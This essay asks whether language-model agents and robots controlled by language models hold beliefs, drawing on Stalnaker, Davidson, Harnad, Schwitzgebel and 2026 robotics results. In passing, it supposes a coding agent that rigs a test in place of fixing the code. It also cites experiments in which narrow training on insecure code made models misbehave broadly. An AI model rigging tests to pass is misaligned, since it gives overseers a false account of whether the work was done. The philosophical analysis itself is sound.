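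The theorem also leaves little room for false beliefs, because it relies on the agent's success to recover the environment's true probabilities. In the library example, the best evidence of belief came from a failure. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that would handle mistakes. If we assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

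A world model in this sense is also general. It covers what would probably happen if the agent edited a function that the test uses. The coding agent was wrong about which function the test used, which is a particular fact. The agent in the original theorem could never make this kind of mistake, because it always sees the whole state of its environment.

### Borrowed goals and missing memories

Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate partly because the user sets a coding agent's goals in a prompt, so any desire we attribute to the agent depends on the user's instructions. But many human goals also come from other people. A plumber wants to fix a particular tap because a customer asked him to, and nobody concludes that he has no beliefs about the tap. Stalnaker's definitions don't mention where a desire comes from, and the theorem just takes the goal as an input.

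The plumber does the job because of wants of his own, such as wanting to be paid, and the agent may have no such wants. I don't see why this matters for belief, as long as the agent really pursues the goal it was given.

We can check whether an agent has the goal of a working program by seeing whether it does things the instruction never mentioned, such as looking for a second copy of the function. If a colleague repairs the program while the agent is still working, an agent with that goal should also notice and stop.

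They also worry that each session starts afresh, so the agent could open the same wrong file and make the same useless edit tomorrow. This shows that its beliefs about the library's program don't last, but a belief can be brief. A man with severe amnesia who sees rain through the window believes that it is raining, even if he forgets it by lunch. Developers can also add memory, as Park's team did. What the model learned in training, such as which years are leap years, is available in every session.

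Goldstein and Levinstein's last worry comes from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training gives models shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. An agent's behavior is influenced by its original training on text, its later training on ratings, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and none of these clearly takes priority. Its apparent goals may therefore not form a coherent set of desires.

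Some evidence suggests more coherence than this. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The training seems to have changed the models' whole character and not just one habit, though this also shows how easily that character can change.

The patchwork is a bigger problem for desire than for belief. Suppose the coding agent sometimes repairs the function and sometimes rigs the test, depending on trivial details of the prompt. We would have trouble saying what it wants, but both actions depend on the same information, that the program counts one day where the test expects two. On Stalnaker's definitions, the agent must have some desire at the time to have a belief, but that desire can vary from one occasion to the next.

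### A tool call is more text

A language model with tools can arguably act by outputting tokens, provided its scaffolding reliably carries out the commands they express. Similarly, a captain turns her ship by saying "hard to port," because the crew reliably does what she says. A skeptic could object that nothing has changed since GPT-3, since the model still only outputs tokens and the scaffolding carries out the commands. But a person's brain also only sends signals down nerves, and the muscles produce the movement.

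Before coding agents were common, a programmer could get much the same result by hand. She copied a command from a chatbot, ran it on her computer, and pasted the error message back into the chat. If she did the scaffolding's job faithfully enough, the chatbot would have received the same text as an agent and could have found the second copy of the function in the same way. So the difference between a chatbot and an agent is partly who does the copying, and it would be odd if belief depended on that.

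The source of the text a tool returns does matter. If the programmer invents an error message, the model gets no correction from the world, even though it can't tell the invented message from a real one. But chimpanzees can't always tell a picture of an apple from an apple either, and being fooled by a picture is a way of having a false belief.

### Do tools create belief or reveal it?

A model's weights are the same with and without scaffolding, so a developer can move the same model from a coding agent to a plain chat window and back. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes pure language models from LLM+ systems, which add such things as images, database queries, code execution or a body. He finds it arguable that the extended systems are better candidates for humanlike consciousness. If they are also better candidates for belief, the tools may create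 the belief, in which case it belongs to the larger system of model and scaffolding, or they may only reveal a belief that the text-only model already had.

Suppose someone copies the coding agent's log, up to just before its first edit, into a plain chat with the same model. No scaffolding is running, so nothing the model writes will change the library's program. Because the model receives the same tokens, it computes the same activations and assigns the same probabilities to the next token. If the coding agent believed at that moment that the test used the first file, then whatever inner state that belief involved is also present in the chat.

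Someone who thinks that tools create belief therefore can't point to anything inside the model at that moment, and has to say that believing consists partly in being connected, because only the agent's next command will change a file. This position is consistent, but it makes belief strangely fragile. If the network failed just before the edit, the agent would stop believing anything about the program, even though it had learned nothing new and would carry on as before once the network came back. Joe kept his belief about his beer when somebody armed the bomb, and a dropped connection seems no different.

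But the copied log only partly supports the other side. The chat has that inner state only because the log contains what the tools returned. Before the agent opened the file, nothing in the model could have been about the library's day-counting function in particular. The model had only general information, such as that February 2024 had 29 days, or that a project can contain two copies of the same function. So the tools gave the model something new to have beliefs about, as eyes do for a person, and also let it act on information it already had.

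### The implant and the scaffolding

The locked-in man's implant mostly did the second of these things. He could already hear, so he knew about the barbecue without it. The implant let him say so, and his messages showed what he already believed.

We can look for something similar in a coding agent by examining the commands it gives before it receives any results. Suppose the agent has read only the request and the two dates, and its first command searches the project for "February." Whatever guided that search was already in the model or in the text it had received. This doesn't prove that the guiding state was a belief, but if it was, the tool didn't create it.

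The comparison fails because scaffolding, unlike the man's implant, often supplies the goal and sometimes the method. The man's goals were his own, so if the implant's software had suggested goulash soup by itself, nobody would have taken the request as his. Similarly, if the developer's instructions include "always check for duplicate functions," the agent's search is weaker evidence about the model. Researchers could separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's by running the same model in several kinds of scaffolding, and several models in the same scaffolding. Behavior that persists when the scaffolding changes probably comes from the model.

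A model's training history also matters. Developers now often train models to use tools, so a model in a chat without tools may have practiced thousands of repairs that it can't carry out there.

| Model | Trained with tools | Connected to tools now | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 at a terminal | No | No | A child who has never been able to signal |
| GPT-3 placed in scaffolding | No | Yes | The same child with her first means of signaling |
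| A recent coding model in a plain chat | Yes | No | Scott Smith under curare |
| The same coding model in scaffolding | Yes | Yes | Smith after the drug wore off |

For the recent coding model, it is more natural to say that connecting it to tools reveals its beliefs. It has learned to act and is temporarily unable to, so even a dispositionalist can say its dispositions are blocked. GPT-3 is a harder case because, under Strawson's rule, it may never have had the relevant dispositions. A representationalist could still say that connecting it to tools revealed beliefs it already had.

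### Whose belief is it?

If the belief belongs to the larger system, we need to know where that system ends. Suppose the agent writes "the test uses the second copy" in a file of notes, and the developer then replaces the model with one from another company. The new model reads the note and carries on. The note seems to be testimony for the new model rather than a belief that the system kept throughout. Similarly, a night doctor who takes over a ward and reads "suspected pneumonia" in a patient's notes treats it as the day doctor's testimony, and may reject it after examining the patient. A model can also reject a note if the test results contradict it.

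This counts somewhat against treating the sentences in Smallville's memory stream as beliefs in their own right. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that human memories also do nothing until we recall them, and that we sometimes distrust them. Chalmers would probably be sympathetic, since he thinks a notebook can contain some of its owner's beliefs. The answer is more convincing for a file that only one agent uses and normally trusts than for notes that anyone might have written.

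Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for the owner of a model's mental states. The model itself is a poor candidate because it behaves so differently in different conversations. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run partly in New York and partly in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Of the candidates others have proposed, they prefer the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They also take seriously two newer views that involve the persona the model has adopted. Chalmers prefers a *thread*, which can survive a change of model partway through the conversation.

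The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses the results of its earlier processing. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. But the model could recompute all of this from the transcript, so the reply may not persuade Birch. His argument is stronger for long coding tasks. When the log becomes too long for the model to process, scaffolding may replace the early part with a summary, and then only the summary connects the agent to its earlier work.

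Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on how far a model's apparent beliefs belong to the model and how far to a single run. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another. So different runs of a model seem to share some apparent beliefs and form others of their own. None of these runs used tools, so a model doesn't need scaffolding to form states that last only for one run.

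The information behind the Smallville party was similarly split between a file and the model. The plan to hold the party on Valentine's Day was in one resident's file, and a copy of GPT-3.5 without that file had no such plan. But nobody had to write in the file that a party needs guests, or that guests need to know when to come, because the model had learned this from text before anyone gave it a party to organize. On Stalnaker's definitions, what it had learned wasn't a belief until there was a desire it could help satisfy, while a representationalist can say that the model already believed it.

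## Language models that control robots

A coding agent works on files, while a language model controlling a robot sees objects such as cups and doors through a camera and moves them with motors. If the model wrongly takes a cup to be within reach, the gripper misses it. *Robot-Use Agents* presents the move from coding agents to robots as a small step, since any physical robot may soon be one more tool that a language model can operate. In that case, most of what we can say about a coding agent's beliefs also applies to a robot's, unless there is some reason why physical objects should matter more to belief than files do.

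### From a picture to a movement

Google's PaLM-E (2023) was an early language model for robots. It took in camera images along with words, as vision-language models do, and wrote a plan in English. If someone wanted something to clean up a spilled drink, the plan would include steps such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge." A separate network, trained to carry out short instructions like these, moved the robot. PaLM-E then received a new image and wrote the next step, so it could write "pick up the sponge" again if the sponge had slipped out of the gripper.

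PaLM-E's output was still ordinary text. Later that year, Google's RT-2 treated movements like words. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves left or right, into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If an arm can move up to 5 centimeters either way at a time, one step is about 0.4 millimeters. The model learned to respond to a picture and an instruction with a short string of these tokens. Software turned the string into motor commands, the arm moved, and the model received the next picture. Researchers call such a system a vision-language-action model.

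Google DeepMind's recent robots combine the two designs. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes an action model that controls the body and a planning model that talks to people, chooses the next step and checks progress. When someone tells the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The planner also has to detect when a step is finished, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner finds such moments in video with 91.3 percent accuracy.

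### Robots in late 2026

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a new version of the action model in November. Google DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo 2 robot, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. The planning model tracked the work while the new model moved the arms and hands. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate, but Google did not publish the number of attempts, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had brought large gains and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

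General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then tried it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

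Real robots are harder to control. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the company XDOF tested models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt, and it had improved at pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had found that earlier models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but did better when they supervised a ready-made controller. In November 2026, however, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two general language models above every system designed specifically for robots.

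These scores measure skill more than belief. A robot that drops a plate beside the rack may have been right about where both were. If it carefully lowers the plate into an open drawer, it seems to have mistaken the drawer for the rack. Both count as failures, but only the second suggests a false belief.

### An interrogator in the same room

Davidson wanted the interrogator to see a speaker responding to things they could both observe. This is easy with a robot in a kitchen. Someone asks for the blue mug, and the robot says it is behind the kettle and reaches there. She then moves the mug to a shelf in view of the robot's camera and checks whether the robot changes both what it says and where it reaches. Next she moves the mug again while the camera is pointing elsewhere. If the robot still says the mug is on the shelf and reaches there, its words and movements are wrong in the same way,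 which is better evidence of a false belief than either would be alone.

We can also compare a coding agent's words with its actions, but only someone who understands programs can judge whether they fit. The comparison is easier with a kitchen robot, because anyone in the room can see where its hand goes.

The comparison is less straightforward, though, when a robot has separate planning and action models. The planner's text might place the mug on the shelf while the action model, using its own images, locates it behind the kettle. Or the two might agree only because both received the same picture. Researchers could give them different pictures and see which one the arm follows. If the arm goes where the planner's picture shows the mug, the planner's statements and the robot's movements probably have a common source.

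### Whose history is it?

Davidson also thought a machine needed the right kind of history, and most of a robot's skill comes from events it wasn't part of. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings. One company's robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter with only cameras and no force sensors. Skills also transfer between types of robot. According to Parada, a new two-armed robot typically needs fewer than 200 examples of its own, even if its shape and sensors are very different from those of earlier robots. A robot may therefore handle mugs well on its first day because people once steered other robots.

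These recordings connect the robot with actual mugs more directly than a written description would. The robot responds to mugs as it does because of what happened when earlier robots picked them up. The copy of Davidson that lightning made from a log had no such connection. Davidson required a thinking machine to have done the learning itself, and he might not have accepted other machines' experience as a substitute. But if this robot and the one that made the recordings now run the same model, it is hard to see why the word "mug" should mean less in this one.

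A robot's own history matters more for its beliefs about particular things. A robot can't learn from other robots' recordings that it left the blue mug behind the kettle. It has to have been there, or somebody has to tell it. The test by Artificial Analysis is an odd case because each of a model's ten scored runs on a task started from a copy of the same notes. All ten had the same past, and each could learn from that past only through what the model had written down during practice.

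Training robots in simulation raises the problem in Putnam's example of the man who had known only cogs. Suppose a robot has learned about plates only in simulation and then encounters a real one. Davidson would have reason to say that the robot was mistaken when it called this one a plate. In practice, developers usually start from a model that has already learned from text and photographs, which trace back to real plates. The model's word "plate" is therefore already connected to real plates before the simulation teaches it to handle them.

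### Harnad's robotic test

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, thought Turing's test covered only half of what a person can do. In "Other Bodies, Other Minds" (1991), he proposed the Total Turing Test. To pass it, a candidate must talk and do everything else people can do in the world of objects and other people, and people must be unable to tell its performance from a person's.

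Harnad had two reasons. First, we credit other people with minds because of what they say and do, and we have no better evidence, so it would be arbitrary to ask more of a robot that matched them in both. He accepted that such a robot might still have no mind, but he thought we face the same uncertainty about one another. Second, a system that can pick out a zebra, walk up to it and call it a zebra has connected the word with the animal, and that connection doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation.

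Harnad also suspected that nothing could pass the written test for long without the abilities measured by the robotic test. This is now much less likely, because language models could hold a good conversation before they could control a robot to pick up an object. But he had in mind a correspondence that could last a lifetime, and no experiment has run that long.

No robot in 2026 comes close to passing the whole test, as the laundry results show. The man with ALS who spelled with a tone wouldn't come close either, and he plainly had beliefs, so the test is a poor account of what belief requires. It is also a very strict standard of evidence. A system could fall far short of it and still give us good reason to think it has some beliefs. Chimpanzees, for example, can't hold a conversation, but we learned a good deal from which boxes they chose.

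### Something at stake

Some embodied and enactive theorists, who hold that minds depend on living bodies and what they do, would not be satisfied by a robot that passed. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn." Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) starts from bacteria that swim toward sugar. Sugar is food only for something that needs it, and bacteria need it because they must keep rebuilding themselves or fall apart. These needs make some conditions good for them and others bad. On the strongest version of this view, belief requires this kind of life, because things can go wrong for a system only if it has something to lose.

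The view would explain why Davidson's survival robot makes mistakes only from its designer's point of view. If the robot breaks, only the designer loses anything.

Giving the robot a battery doesn't obviously change this. Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task — but nails Robin Williams impression* describes a test in which an office robot's power ran low. One language model produced a stream of jokes about its predicament, and other models responded differently. A robot with a flat battery can start again the next day intact, whereas a bacterium that stops rebuilding itself soon dies. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed going further by building robots that have soft, easily damaged bodies and must keep themselves within safe limits.

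The main reply to this argument is that having needs is different from taking things to be true. An oak needs water and may die without it, but few people think it believes anything. Enactivists can answer that life is only one of the things belief requires. Even so, harm and error are different. Suppose a hiker wrongly believes a bear is following her, hurries, and reaches the hut just before a storm that would have caught her in the open. Her belief helped her, but it was false because no bear was following her, regardless of what she needed.

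Two robots might fetch medicine on the same ward, one powered by a cable and the other by a battery that it has to recharge. Both go to the second drawer for the pills and say that the pills are there. If the robot on the cable has no belief about the pills, it is hard to see how needing to recharge could give the other one such a belief. Replacing the battery with a body that decays and heals might make the need less trivial, but it would still concern the robot's upkeep and not the pills.

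Stakes may matter more for desire. If only something that can be harmed can want anything, the robot wants nothing, and on Stalnaker's definitions it then believes nothing either. But Stalnaker defined wanting as a disposition to bring something about, and a robot can have that disposition without caring about the outcome. A real need would still help anyone studying the robot. If it had to keep itself charged, they could assume it had at least that goal, as they can assume a chimpanzee likes apple.

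### Schwitzgebel's nursing robot

The ward robot is adapted from Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. In his version, somebody secretly moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer, and people will naturally say that it thinks the pills are there. A sophisticated robot would also tell others to look in that drawer. When it found the pills missing, it would ask whether someone had moved them and search or call for help, or at least not offer the patient an empty hand.

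Superficialism about belief is the view that whether something believes a proposition depends on facts that are fairly easy to observe, not on its underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but anyone with the same pattern of behavior, feeling and thought would be just as extraverted with a different brain. He counts conscious experience as part of the surface, as he did in his earlier account.

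He doesn't expect people to agree any time soon on whether robots are conscious, so he defines a practical notion, belief*, that leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, uses the fact in answering related questions, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, and doesn't waver without new evidence. In March 2025 he judged that chatbots met this standard for Paris but not for many less familiar facts. For example, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. He also wrote that the situation was changing fast.

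A robot's dispositions can also include rolling to the drawer that holds the pills. People on the ward will need to know whether the robot will go straight there or have to search, and the obvious way to ask is "Does it know where the pills are?" Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "believe*" and eventually use "believe" for robots too.

One objection is that this lets usefulness decide what is true. He does say that an attribution of belief "need only be good enough" for the purposes at hand. A driver may find it useful to say that a traffic light thinks nobody is waiting, but the light has no such thought. And if a nurse and a judge have different purposes, then on this view the same robot might believe something on the ward but not in court.

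The traffic light is the easier case to answer. Usefulness can settle what a word means without settling what it applies to. A fairground may set the minimum height for a ride at 120 centimeters because that is convenient, but a child's height doesn't depend on convenience. Similarly, the light fails the test for belief* because it does almost none of the things on the list. The nurse and the judge are harder cases, because their purposes really would decide whether a robot that meets half the list has belief*. Schwitzgebel accepts vague borders of this kind for human beliefs and personality traits as well.

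The objection is stronger against the prediction that the word "believe" will change its meaning. If people came to say "believe" for belief*, they would be asking a new question and leaving the old one open. Schwitzgebel grants this for consciousness, which he thinks people would keep debating using different words. A representationalist would add that the new use doesn't depend on whether the robot has an inner state that represents the pills' location.

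Schwitzgebel replies by imagining two friends who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They act, feel and reason alike, but one has a very different inner structure. He argues that if "belief" applied only to the other friend, we would want another word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word far more often. This seems right about friends we know well. With a new robot, we have seen only a few of its dispositions, and its inner workings are one of the best guides to the rest. Until the hospital replaces the cabinet, a robot that follows a fixed list of drawers may behave just like one that keeps track of the pills. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because on his view the two robots had different dispositions all along, and looking inside them was a way to find that out.
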